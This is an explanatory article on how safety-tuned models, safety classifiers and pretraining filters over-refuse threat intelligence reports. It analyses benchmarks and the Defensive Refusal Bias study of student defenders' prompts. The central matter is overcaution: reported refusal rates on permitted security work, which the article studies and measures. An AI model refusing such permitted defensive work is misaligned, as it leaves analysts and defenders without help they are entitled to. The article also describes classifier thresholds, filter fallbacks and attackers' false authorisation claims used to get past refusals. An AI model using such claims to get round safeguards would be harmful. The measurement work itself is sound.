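# Over-refusal and false positives on threat intelligence text in safety-tuned models

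## What a threat intelligence report contains and how safety systems judge it

A threat intelligence report describes an attacker's tools, methods and traces so that other organisations can detect and stop the same attacker. Security companies, government agencies and independent researchers publish these reports, many of which are free to read. Defenders increasingly use large language models for security work, but developers train these models to refuse requests that look like hacking, and some also run a separate automated check on users' requests. A report on a ransomware attack has to discuss ransomware, so a safeguard that reacts to the subject may block a request from someone trying to stop the attack. This is an over-refusal if the developer's policy was intended to allow the request.

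### The parts of a report

*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes threat intelligence reports as mostly prose about who the attackers are, how they behave, and which systems and information they target. In a phrase the manual borrows, the purpose of sharing these reports is for "one organization's detection" to "become another's prevention".

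A recent example is the FBI's *#StopRansomware* (2026), a 21-page advisory on a ransomware group called Gunra, which the bureau issued in August 2026 with four other US agencies and the South Korean police. It describes the group's attacks from the firewall flaws that let the attackers in to the encryption of the victim's files. Each step is labelled with a code from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker tactics and techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. A table lists 14 tools the group used, including the password extractor Mimikatz and everyday software such as 7-Zip and Slack, with a warning that the presence of a tool proves nothing by itself. The advisory then lists indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intrusion that defenders can search for. These include more than a dozen network addresses, four domains, four file hashes (short fingerprints computed from a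 file's contents) and the email addresses the group used for ransom talks. The advisory also prints, in full, a command that deletes the backup copies Windows keeps.

Some reports also include ready-made detection rules. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, released its advisory on the Rhysida ransomware with a YARA rule from the FBI. YARA is a format for patterns that identify malicious files. Sigma does a similar job for event logs, and *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) describes it as a library of detection rules from the security community.

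Defenders rely on indicators to identify, trace and block malicious activity, according to *RFC 9424* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues). *From IOCs to Regex* (2026) says that analysts search reports for indicators to write monitoring rules or guide forensic investigations. Indicators also go stale quickly. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) notes that an attacker can easily change an address or a domain, and that the field has been shifting its attention to behaviour, which is harder to change.

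The content of the reports fits that shift. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities*, Das, Banik and colleagues (2026) coded 150 reports by hand and matched 1,273 descriptions of attacker behaviour to ATT&CK. That is about eight and a half behaviours per report, and slightly more in total than all the files, domains, IPv4 addresses and web links in the same reports (1,185). They included only reports with enough technical detail, so the average vendor blog post probably describes fewer behaviours. Still, the account of how the attack worked stays useful longer than the rest of a report, and it also reads the most like instructions.

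### An invented excerpt

The excerpt below is a short imitation of a threat intelligence report. The group and its malware are invented, the domain and IP address are reserved for documentation, and the words in capitals replace a command that a real report would include.

> In March the group Copper Heron emailed false invoices to payroll staff at three freight companies (T1566.001). The attachment installed a small program that fetched a larger one, Tallowbox, from the group's server (T1105). Tallowbox wrote itself into the registry keys that Windows reads at logon, so it survived a restart (T1547.001). Before encrypting any files, the operators deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps (T1490). One machine's log recorded the command BACKUP-TOOL DELETE ALL-COPIES NO-PROMPT. The indicators are invoice-sync[.]example, 203.0.113[.]25 and the file hash of Tallowbox. Detection systems should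 raise an alert when a program that came from an email attachment writes to a logon key, or when anything except the backup service deletes backup copies.

| Part of the excerpt | What defenders do with it | What it shares with an attacker's notes |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence from email to encryption | Look for the same sequence in their own logs | The order of operations |
| ATT&CK codes | Check which of these techniques their tools already detect | Little: a code names a technique without explaining how to carry it out |
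| The deletion command | Search process logs for the same line | Nearly everything: in a real report, the line would work for anyone who pasted it |
| Domain, address, hash | Block them and search past traffic for them | The group's own list of its servers, useless to other attackers |
| The detection rule | Install it | A hint about what to avoid |

Defenders can use every row, so the excerpt can't be cleanly divided into safe and dangerous parts. The command is the hardest case because defenders and attackers can both use the same string. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) make the same point about questions in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, noting that a defender who asks how a persistence mechanism works (Tallowbox gained persistence from the logon keys) uses the words an attacker would use.

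Publishers weigh the benefit to defenders against the risk of misuse before they release a report. The FBI advisory is marked TLP:CLEAR, which a source may use when information carries minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse. The agencies that printed the deletion command evidently thought it would help defenders more than attackers. A safeguard that flags the same page overrides that judgement, usually without access to the agencies' reasons.

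### Three systems, one excerpt

Suppose an analyst at a fourth freight company pastes the excerpt into a chatbot and asks for a summary and a list of things to search for.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline some requests. The model can base its decision on the whole conversation, including the task, the pasted text, earlier messages and any instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. It cannot check who is typing, and an attacker can also write "I work in security". In this case the task should be enough to decide, because a summary of a document the user already has gives an attacker almost nothing. A request to build Tallowbox from the same text would be different. The model can also answer in part, for instance by summarising the attack but leaving out the command.

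An analyst who is wrongly refused knows it, and can rephrase, try another tool or read the report herself. Campbell and colleagues point out that an automated agent may be unable to do any of these, and may fail without anyone noticing. The opposite error, a harmful answer, helps one user with one request.

A safety classifier is a separate automated system that screens a model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as smaller AI systems that work during an interaction, alongside training that makes the model itself decline. They run on every request to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, according to an Anthropic help page. Depending on how it was built, a classifier may receive only the latest message, the whole exchange, or the draft answer as well. In the simplest design it outputs a score, so it can't summarise the excerpt and leave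 out the command. It can block what it flags or trigger a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead of the one the analyst asked for. If a harmful request gets past the classifier, the model may still decline.

Whether blocking the analyst's request would be an error depends on the policy. The list of permitted and forbidden uses that Anthropic published for Fable 5's classifiers counts threat hunting, incident response, malware reverse engineering and high-level descriptions of cyber activity as benign. Summarising the excerpt is therefore benign, and blocking it would be an over-refusal. Yet the same list prohibits ransomware and the use of phishing to deliver malware, and the excerpt describes both. The policy is based on what the user wants done, so a classifier that has learned mainly to recognise subjects will get this request wrong. Its training examples determine whether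 it learns to recognise the subject or the intended use.

A pretraining filter is a rule or classifier that removes text from the training corpus before the model learns from it. It runs months before the analyst makes her request, and its only input is the document, perhaps with the name of the site it came from. It therefore can't account for the fact that she already has the report and only wants it shorter, which is what justified allowing her request. The filter can assess only whether text of this kind belongs in the corpus, so its decision on the Copper Heron report is the same for every future reader.

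Nobody receives an error message when a filter wrongly drops a report from the training data. The loss affects all later users of the model, and the developer would have to train it further to reverse the loss. An analyst can still paste the report into a conversation, and other documents may contain the same facts. Neither helps much if the filter drops most reports of the same type, because the model then lacks the background to connect a new log entry with a known technique. If the filter wrongly keeps a document, the model may learn something its developer wanted to withhold, though refusal training and classifiers can still keep the model from sharing it with users.

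Mistakes are also harder to define for a filter, because it needs a policy on documents and a usage policy covers only requests. One developer might remove the excerpt because of the deletion command, another might keep it because its purpose is defensive, and a third might cut only the line with the command. The filter's builders have to settle this before anyone can calculate its error rate.

### Counting the errors

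Many classifiers score each item, say from 0 to 1, and flag everything at or above a chosen value called the threshold. Suppose one such classifier screens 10,000 requests, and experts later sort them into harmful and benign. The counts in the table are invented. Each row after the first covers a subset of the requests in the row above it.

| Requests counted | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, passed | Benign, flagged | Benign, passed | False-positive rate | Recall | Precision |
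|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic (10,000) | 90 | 10 | 198 | 9,702 | 2% | 90% | 31% |
| Security requests (1,000) | 90 | 10 | 180 | 720 | 20% | 90% | 33% |
| Requests about threat reports (60) | 8 | 2 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 80% | 24% |

The last three columns follow from the counts:

- The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that the system flags. In the first row that is 198 out of 9,900.
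- Recall is the share of harmful items that the system flags, here 90 out of 100.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, here 90 out of 288.

All three rows come from one classifier with one threshold. The 2% is low mainly because 9,000 of the requests have nothing to do with security, and the classifier flagged only 18 of those. The bottom row applies to an analyst who works on threat reports all day, and half of her legitimate requests fail. Both the first figure, which a developer might publish, and the third, which she might complain about, are accurate.

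Measured refusal rates show the same spread. Campbell and colleagues pooled three models' answers to requests from a student cyber defence competition. The models refused 12.2% of all requests, 34.3% of malware analysis requests and no log analysis requests. All the requests were legitimate, so each figure is a false-positive rate, but the rates vary too much by task for any one of them to represent security work as a whole.

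Changing the threshold changes these numbers without changing what the classifier has learned. If the Copper Heron request scores 0.55, it passes at a threshold of 0.6 and fails at 0.5. Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false-positive rate but cannot reduce either, so a developer who worries more about missing attacks than about annoying customers will set it low. Anthropic deliberately does something similar, blocking some probably benign requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones. It calls these blocked requests the "safety margin".

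Precision also depends on how common harmful requests are. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful and the classifier kept its 90% recall and 2% false-positive rate, it would catch 9 of them and flag about 200 benign ones, for a precision of roughly 4%. Low precision may therefore reflect the rarity of harmful requests more than the quality of the classifier.

*A SoK for SoCs* ran the Sigma rules on records of malware behaviour that contained 254 labelled ATT&CK techniques. The rules found 37, missed 217 and reported 160 that were not in the labels, giving a recall of 15% and a precision of 19%. The false-positive rate cannot be calculated from these counts, because they do not include the techniques that the rules correctly left unreported. The rules were at some disadvantage because they are written for Windows event logs, and the researchers had to convert the records into that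 format. On the same material, three language models found techniques that the rules could not, with far fewer false positives, though all three missed masquerading, a common technique labelled in 21 reports. Fixed rules may therefore be a poor substitute when a safeguard blocks a language model from doing this work.

The choice of denominator matters even more for a pretraining filter. Saha and colleagues followed the links in Malpedia, a public index of malware and threat groups, and downloaded 14,983 distinct reports. A filter could delete all of these reports from a training corpus of many millions of web pages and its overall false-positive rate would barely rise, so the loss would be visible only in a separate count for threat intelligence reports.

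## Benchmarks: borderline prompts and threat-report tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. A few security benchmarks directly count how often models refuse harmless requests that sound like attacks. Others test how well models understand real threat material, but their scores may not show refusals separately.

### CyberSecEval 2 and the False Refusal Rate

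An early attempt to put a number on over-refusal in security came from Meta in April 2024. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), in *CyberSecEval 2*, defined the False Refusal Rate (FRR) as the percentage of benign prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for unsafe ones:

FRR = 100 × (benign prompts refused ÷ all benign prompts)

The prompts were meant to be "borderline", which means they concern cybersecurity and look malicious to a model but are harmless and show no bad intent. A model that declined 35 of 50 such prompts would have a false refusal rate (FRR) of 70%. This is a false-positive rate calculated only on hard cases.

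The prompts cover many topics, including cyber defence. The paper's example of an ambiguous request is one for help scanning a network's ports, or checking which services on its machines accept connections. The request is ambiguous because attackers scan other people's networks the same way administrators scan their own. The paper doesn't give the number of borderline prompts or explain how the team wrote them. It describes them as requests for help with technical subjects, so they probably contain few pasted reports, if any.

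For comparison, the team used harmful requests from the first version of the suite. They had written prompt fragments by hand, combined them, and used a language model to vary the wording. The requests are for help with ten categories of attacker behaviour from ATT&CK, and a second model judges whether each answer complies.

In March and April 2024 the team tested Meta's Llama 3 and CodeLlama families, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. The paper plots the models on a chart and gives few exact figures in its text. Several models had an FRR below 15%, while CodeLlama-70B's was 70%. The models complied with 28% of the harmful requests on average, down from 52% in the first version's tests, and the Llama 3 family complied least. The two averages come from different sets of models, so the drop doesn't show how much any single model changed.

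Neither number is enough to judge a model by itself, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect record on harmful requests and an FRR of 100%. CodeLlama-70B came close to that. It resisted harmful requests about as well as the other leading models but refused several times as many benign ones, so its extra refusals seem to have added little safety. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff was small and that many models could help with borderline requests while still rejecting most attacks.

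That conclusion rests on comparing models that also differ in size, training data and coding ability. A cleaner test would be to train one model to several degrees of strictness and measure both rates each time. The closed models may also have had extra safeguards around them, as the paper acknowledges, so some of their refusals may not have come from the models themselves.

Models complied least with harmful requests about evading detection or executing code, and most with those about exploring a network. The gap between these groups shrank from 34 percentage points in the first version to 10 in the second, which the team took as a sign that newer models recognise more kinds of attack. A threat report usually describes several of these behaviours, so if a model refuses based on topic, more passages in each report could now trigger a refusal.

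These figures describe models that their developers replaced long ago. Later test sets still pair harmful requests with benign ones, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 collections of malicious-code prompts. The review's main example is MOCHA, which takes its benign half from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Those are ordinary programming exercises, so a model could do well on them and still refuse anything that mentions malware.

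Like any count of over-refusals, FRR depends on the policy. If a developer doesn't want its model to help with port scans, refusing to do so is correct. *CyberDualEval* (2026) therefore makes the policy adjustable. Its tasks are to analyse a software flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write an exploit. The model should always do the analysis and always refuse the exploit. For the proof of concept there are five settings, from refusing every request to granting every one. At the middle setting, the model should refuse only when the flaw scores 3 or more on a scale of how easily it could become a weapon. The benchmark can then measure whether refusals rise with the danger, which is more useful than measuring agreement with one company's rules. But its tasks are about software flaws, and none involves reading a threat report.

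### Tests built on real threat material

*CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first benchmarks for threat intelligence work. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and scored 4,610 of CTIBench's questions. Of these, 2,500 are multiple-choice, and 2,000 give a short description of a software vulnerability and ask the model to name the type of flaw or rate its severity. Another 60 ask for the ATT&CK techniques in a text, and 50 ask which group was behind a described attack. Only these last 110 questions, about 2% of those scored, resemble reading a threat report.

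*Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), which reviews benchmarks for police responding to cyber incidents, describes CTIBench's scoring as typically exact match or F1, which combines precision and recall. Neither has a separate value for a refusal. The audit found that CTIBench leaves out any answer its code cannot parse on the task of naming the type of flaw. Google's Gemma-4 gave two parseable answers out of 1,000, both correct, and scored 100%. Counting the other 998 as wrong gives 0.2%. Refusals were not the main cause, because the same model scored 70.9% when the auditors standardised the set-up. But the same rule would also exclude refusals, since they don't contain a valid answer.

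*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, is closer to an analyst's job. It has 588 multiple-choice questions about 45 real threat intelligence reports from CrowdStrike and three US government sources: CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI's internet crime centre. Models received each report as page images and had to choose every correct option and no wrong one. They did so on 43% to 53% of the questions, compared with under 2% for random guessing, and scored 5 to 10 percentage points higher when given the text instead. A second test has 609 questions about logs recorded while malware, including ransomware and password stealers, ran in an isolated system. Models scored only 23% to 34% on it.

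Deason and colleagues do not report how many requests the models refused or how many calls providers' filters blocked, but their charts give the number of parsable responses for each model. Subtracting that number from 588 gives a rough upper limit on outright refusals, since the remainder also includes badly formatted answers and failed calls. When a large share of a model's responses failed to parse at first, the team adjusted the instructions to encourage the right format. This is reasonable for measuring reasoning, but the change could also have affected how often the model refused.

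Research on extracting information from reports has moved towards longer, more realistic texts. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) criticises earlier accuracy claims for not using real reports, and notes that the inputs in one earlier test averaged 163 words. It tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 real reports. Length probably affects refusals too, because a full report contains many more passages that a classifier might flag than a short extract does.

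Output formats can make a refusal hard to recognise. *CTI2TTP* (2026) asks the model for a list of ATT&CK techniques and tells it to return an empty list if the report supports none. A model could also refuse by returning an empty list, and the output would look the same. The prompt in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) requires a last line that starts with "Answer:" and lists the techniques. A refusal would normally lack that line, so a program that looks only for the line would find nothing to score.

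*Beyond Single Reports* (2026) combined several reports on each attack campaign because no single report covered all the techniques. For the campaign against XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, new reports stopped adding much after the 22nd. A refusal on one report may do little harm if other reports describe the same behaviour, but reading more reports wouldn't help if a model tended to refuse every report about that kind of behaviour. Even a few missing techniques can matter, since the paper's best method missed only about 10% of all techniques but left out about 23% of the security controls that defenders needed.

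Tuning prompts before scoring can also remove refusals from the results. *A SoK for SoCs* tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM 5.2 on 45 malware records and four campaigns. The researchers tried three versions of their prompts on separate material, then scored the final version once. This process lets researchers reword a prompt that a model declines, so the final scores may not reflect refusals that an analyst would meet on a first attempt.

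*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) follows an analyst's work more closely, from sorting articles to searching for details and drafting a report. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), it includes 488 articles for sorting and 55 web addresses for searching, and analysts judge the output on criteria such as factual accuracy and practical usefulness. Human judges have an advantage here because they can recognize when a model has refused to write a draft.

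*Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) provides the clearest result on a safety classifier, although it concerns criminals' forum posts and not finished reports. The researchers tested whether LlamaGuard, a ready-made safety classifier, could keep posts about hacking and discard posts about drugs, weapons and pornography. With its default policy, LlamaGuard blocked most of the hacking posts along with the rest, because its category for non-violent crime groups cybercrime with drug dealing and fraud. Adding a category for threat intelligence, with malware and stolen credentials among its examples, recovered many more hacking posts but also let through much more unwanted material.

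LlamaGuard arguably applied its own policy correctly when it flagged posts in which criminals discuss crime. The failure came from using a general safety policy to select security material, and a developer who filters training data with an off-the-shelf classifier could make the same mistake. This experiment doesn't show how a classifier treats a defender's report about those criminals.

### How a refusal hides in an accuracy score

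Suppose two models each answer 100 questions about threat reports. The numbers are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 15 |
| Refused or blocked | 0 | 25 |
| Accuracy if refusals count as wrong | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy if the test drops refusals | 60% | 80% |
| Refusal rate | 0% | 25% |

Counting refusals as wrong gives both models a score of 60%, which hides that Model B is more accurate when it answers but refuses more often. An analyst who saw only that score might train Model B on more security text, when its safeguards are the problem. Excluding refusals puts Model B well ahead, at 80%, but leaves out a quarter of the questions. The remaining questions may also be easier, since a model is more likely to refuse the reports with the most attack detail.

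Partial refusals are harder still to spot. The Copper Heron excerpt contains four ATT&CK codes. A model that refuses the task scores zero out of four, the same as a model that attempts it and identifies none of them. A model that omits the code for deleting backups because it treats the subject as dangerous scores three out of four, the same as a model that overlooked that sentence. Changing the denominator would not separate these cases, so somebody has to read the answers.

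Blocked calls cause a similar problem. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), a study of general safety policies, reports that the content filter on Microsoft's Azure cloud service blocked a prompt before the model had produced any output. The researchers received an error message instead of an answer and recorded this as a refusal by the provider. A less careful scoring program might look for an answer in the error message.

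Berriche and colleagues found a case where failed requests were scored as answers, though a content filter wasn't the cause. One benchmark, SecEval, allowed only five tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, while Azure required a limit of at least 16, so every request to GPT-5.4 failed. The scoring program searched the error messages for answer letters and found a few by accident, which gave the model a score of 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. If a content filter blocked only some of the questions, the score would drop less and people would be much less likely to suspect a problem.

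In their own tests, Berriche and colleagues switched off the provider's content filters for both commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that requests wouldn't fail only because the questions were about cybersecurity. That made sense for comparing benchmarks, and it suggests they thought such failures were possible. But it also means their results, on 48,662 questions, don't measure how often the filters would have blocked an ordinary customer. The models could still refuse on their own, and the audit's standard scoring would have counted those refusals as wrong answers.

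Some recent work reports refusal rates as well as scores. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) looks for typical refusal phrases in a model's replies and for a content-filter signal from the provider, and stops an attempt at the first refusal it detects. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it counts refused attempts as failures but reports the refusal rate separately. It also reports the refusal rate beside the score on BOTS v1, an exercise in investigating security logs. A model can refuse a task in one attempt and still earn points on it if another attempt succeeds. The detection method, which the researchers call a heuristic, misses refusals that use unusual wording.

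*CyberDualEval* records a refusal for Claude Opus 5.5 whenever its cyber filter hands the request to the older Opus 5. This is correct for measuring whether Opus 5.5 did the work, but the user still receives an answer, and an analyst who got a good summary from Opus 5 might not call it a refusal. Reports of such results should therefore count these fallbacks separately.

### The evidence on reading reports

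Very little direct evidence shows how often models refuse to read threat intelligence reports. *CyberSecEval 2* gives refusal rates, but for requests for technical help. *CyberSOCEval* uses real reports but gives no refusal rate. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals of legitimate defensive requests, but their material came from a competition. A refusal rate for answering security questions could be too high or too low for summarising a supplied report, because the report gives the model evidence of a defensive purpose but also fills the prompt with descriptions of attacks.

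CyberSOCEval would be a good place to start measuring. Researchers could run its questions twice, with the provider's filter on and off, and record blocked calls, written refusals and formatting failures separately. Its 588 questions come from only 45 reports, about 13 questions each, and a filter triggered by a report may block every question about it. The sample size for estimating how many reports a filter blocks is therefore closer to 45. Even if the filter blocked none of them, the true block rate for similar reports could be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. The reports also come from government sources and one large security company, so the result might not hold for an independent researcher's blog post full of code.

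## Requests from a student cyber defence competition

Scale AI, a US company that builds training data and tests for AI developers, measured refusals of requests from students defending a network. Its paper *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell and colleagues, March 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (NCCDC), each with a single reply from a language model. Unlike the borderline prompts in CyberSecEval 2, these came from people who needed the answers.

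In the contest's final, ten student teams defend a fictional company's network against professional attackers, according to *University of California, Irvine wins Alamo Cup* (2025), an announcement from UTSA, the San Antonio university that hosts the contest. Alex Levinson, one of the study's authors, helps lead the attacking team. He explains in The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) that the attackers bring custom malware the students have never seen. No vendor would have published a report on malware written for the contest, so the students had to work out for themselves what it did.

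Campbell and colleagues treat every prompt from this sanctioned contest as legitimate, so they don't have to sort harmful requests from benign ones, but this broadens what counts as a defensive request. In the one exchange they print in full, a student asks for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, to train a team for a competition try-out. The student is a legitimate user, but a developer could reasonably have a policy against writing that tool. Some of the refusals may therefore not be over-refusals.

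### How the study counted refusals

A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm unable to" or "potentially harmful". It counted 291 refusals, or 12.2% of the replies. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, refused 19.5% of its prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct refused 6.6%. It isn't clear from the paper whether each prompt went to all three models. If the students chose which model to ask, part of the gap could come from differences in the questions each model received.

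The paper and Scale's blog differ on what the 12.2% includes. Campbell and colleagues combine three kinds of refusal: a flat denial, a denial with an explanation or a referral elsewhere, and "degraded assistance", meaning generic advice without usable detail. In the blog post *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) calls the same 12.2% outright refusal and adds that degraded answers would push the figure higher. The published search phrases fit the blog post's account better, since none of them would catch vague advice that came without a denial or a warning.

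To check the program, three members of the team labelled 200 replies by hand. The program classified 50% of them as refusals and the people classified 35%. The two agreed on 80% of replies, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, of 0.60. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90% of replies (kappa 0.80), and a trained classifier agreed on 96.3%. That test used different replies, so the difference in agreement may partly reflect how clearly the models refused.

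Campbell and colleagues conclude from this check that their rates are "conservative upper bounds", but the sample can't be representative. They describe its 200 replies as randomly chosen, yet the program flagged 100 of them. It flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so a random sample would contain about 24 flagged replies.

If the team deliberately picked 100 flagged replies and 100 unflagged ones, the agreement figures imply that 65 of the flagged replies were real refusals and that the program missed 5 refusals among the unflagged ones. Scaled up to all 2,390 replies, that is about 189 real refusals among the flagged replies and 105 that the program missed. The total of 294 would be close to the published 291, but about a third of the flagged replies would not be refusals. Sampling error on the 5 missed refusals alone would allow an overall refusal rate anywhere from about 10% to 18%.

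The errors probably aren't spread evenly across topics either. The program searches for phrases such as "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about a suspicious file might well contain, and "could be used for", which is an ordinary way to explain what a command does. Replies about malware would contain these phrases more often than replies about firewall settings, so the program may overcount refusals on the subjects where the study reports the most.

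### Refusals by task

The models refused 43.8% of system hardening requests (making a machine's settings more secure), 34.3% of malware analysis requests, 22.7% of vulnerability assessment requests and 18.9% of incident response requests. Campbell and colleagues take this to mean that models refuse most often on the tasks where defenders most need help.

Another program sorted the prompts into tasks by keyword. It assigned any prompt that matched several tasks to the first match on a fixed list, which starts with malware analysis and ends with log analysis. A request to search logs for signs of ransomware would therefore count as malware analysis. The log analysis group contains only prompts that didn't mention malware, vulnerabilities, breaches, passwords or firewalls, which partly explains why none of them were refused.

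The labels can also be badly wrong. The study's word patterns would label the Copper Heron excerpt as credential management, because it mentions a file hash and the program links "hash" to passwords. The paper's section on validating these labels has a heading but no text. The paper also doesn't give the number of prompts for any task, so a refusal rate of 43.8% could mean 7 refusals out of 16.

### Attack vocabulary and the embedding analysis

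Campbell and colleagues also looked for eleven attack terms in the prompts: exploit, payload, shell, bypass, crack, brute, dump, pivot, C2, obfuscate and evasion. (C2 is short for command and control, the channel attackers use to direct machines they have taken over.) The models refused 30.5% of prompts with one of these terms and 11.2% of prompts without, a ratio of 2.72.

In the abstract, Campbell and colleagues call the prompts without attack terms "semantically equivalent" to the others, but their comparison doesn't support that. One group contains every prompt with a listed term, and the other contains everything else the students asked, from firewall rules to password resets. A student who writes "payload" is often asking for something different from a student who doesn't. To show that the word itself matters, the team would have needed to send each request both with and without the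 term. They describe such a test in an appendix, with attack terms removed and the meaning kept, but the rewriting instructions printed there remove statements of authorisation and leave the attack terms in.

The team then tested whether models react to particular words or to something broader. They trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models had refused, giving each classifier different information. They scored the classifiers by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a classifier ranks a random refused prompt above a random answered one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

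| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Embeddings and all labels | 0.842 |
| Embeddings only | 0.827 |
| All labels | 0.669 |
| Which model replied | 0.623 |
| Attack terms and authorisation | 0.572 |
| Task | 0.569 |

An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Embeddings predicted refusals well, while the keyword labels did hardly better than chance, so Campbell and colleagues concluded that closeness in meaning to harmful requests drives refusals, rather than simple keyword matching. In support, they found that 32.7% of the ten prompts with embeddings most similar to a refused prompt's were also refused, compared with 12.3% for a prompt that wasn't refused.

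The weak keyword score is much less informative than it looks, because few prompts contained an attack term. The published rates reveal how few. If x is the share of prompts with a term, then

30.5x + 11.2(1 − x) = 12.2

which gives x ≈ 0.05, or roughly 120 prompts. Only one set of whole numbers fits all the published figures:

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack term | 36 | 82 | 118 |
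| No attack term | 255 | 2,017 | 2,272 |
| Total | 291 | 2,099 | 2,390 |

A classifier that knows only whether a prompt contains a term can do no better than rank the 118 above the rest. Its AUC is then

½ + ½ × (36/291 − 82/2,099) = ½ + ½ × (0.124 − 0.039) ≈ 0.54

Most pairs of prompts tie, because 88% of refused prompts and 96% of answered prompts contain none of the eleven terms. Adding the authorisation label raises the best possible score to about 0.56. The team reported 0.572 on held-out data, which is about as high as these two labels could score.

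If attack terms always caused refusal, all 118 prompts with a term would be refused, along with the same 255 others, and the AUC would still be only ½ + ½ × 118/373, or about 0.66. A score near chance therefore mainly shows that students seldom used these eleven terms, and can't show that keywords don't matter.

Claude refused about three times as often as Llama, a ratio close to the one for attack terms. Knowing which model replied gave a higher score, 0.623, because every prompt has a model but only 5% have an attack term. *Limitations of Only Reporting the Odds Ratio*, a simulation study from medicine, warns that ratios for yes-or-no features mislead readers about predictive power unless a measure such as AUC is reported with them. Here, the low AUC for attack terms is also misleading unless readers know how rare those terms are.

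The task score is low for a similar reason. If the team had classified 160 prompts as system hardening, a refusal rate of 43.8% on those alone would have raised the task score to about 0.60, above the reported 0.569, so the hardening group was probably smaller than 160.

The high score for embeddings doesn't settle the matter either, because an embedding reflects a text's words as well as its meaning. The list of eleven keywords omits "malware", "ransomware", "password" and "hack". If a model reacted to those words, embeddings could predict the resulting refusals but the keyword label couldn't. A better comparison would be a classifier that saw every word in the prompt but not their order. If it also scored about 0.83, there would be little evidence that refusals depend on meaning rather than vocabulary. Repeated prompts could also have raised the embeddings' score. If students reused a prompt,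 or if one prompt went to several models, near-identical copies could have ended up in both the training data and the held-out data, and among each other's nearest neighbours.

These eleven terms can't account for most refusals, since 255 of the 291 refused prompts contained none of them. The request for the password-guessing tool is one of the 255. Campbell nevertheless calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data and blames "surface-level lexical cues". The paper concludes nearly the opposite from the same experiment.

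### Stating that the work is authorised

Surprisingly, models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, with phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise), but 11.6% of prompts that didn't. They refused 50% of prompts that contained both an attack term and a mention of authorisation, compared with 28.7% of those with an attack term alone. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may treat a mention of authorisation as a sign that the request is sensitive, or that it may resemble the false claims attackers use to get around refusals.

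The 50% refusal rate for prompts that mention authorisation is based on only ten prompts. The published rates fit only one split of the 118 prompts, with 5 refusals among the 10 that mention authorisation and 31 among the other 108. If mentioning authorisation made no difference, ten prompts drawn at random from the 118 would still include five or more refused prompts about 15% of the time.

The wider comparison covers roughly 130 prompts that mention authorisation, so chance is a less likely explanation there. However, the program recognised authorisation using a flawed list of eleven phrases. The list includes "CTF" and "pentest", which refer to capture-the-flag contests and penetration tests. Both involve breaking into systems with permission, so a student who uses those words is more likely to want an attack tool. The list also includes "defender", which matches Microsoft Defender, the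 antivirus software built into Windows, so some of the prompts may contain no statement of authorisation.

To isolate the effect, the team had a language model rewrite prompts without the authorisation and sent them again. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or about ten fewer refusals. This is better evidence than the raw comparison, but the rewriting also changed other things. In the printed example, "a cybersecurity competition try-out" became "a cybersecurity challenge", and training "our cyber athletes" became an effort to "enhance our skills". The new version still includes an innocent reason for the request, and Llama answered it.

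The other difficulty is that models don't always give the same answer twice. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models and changed only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Between 5% and 12% of prompts switched between refusal, partial help and full help even at the least random setting, and up to 24% did at the most random setting tested. Newer and larger models are also inconsistent. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, repeated ambiguous security questions on five models and found that in 7.3% of pairs of runs, the model fully complied in one run but not the other.

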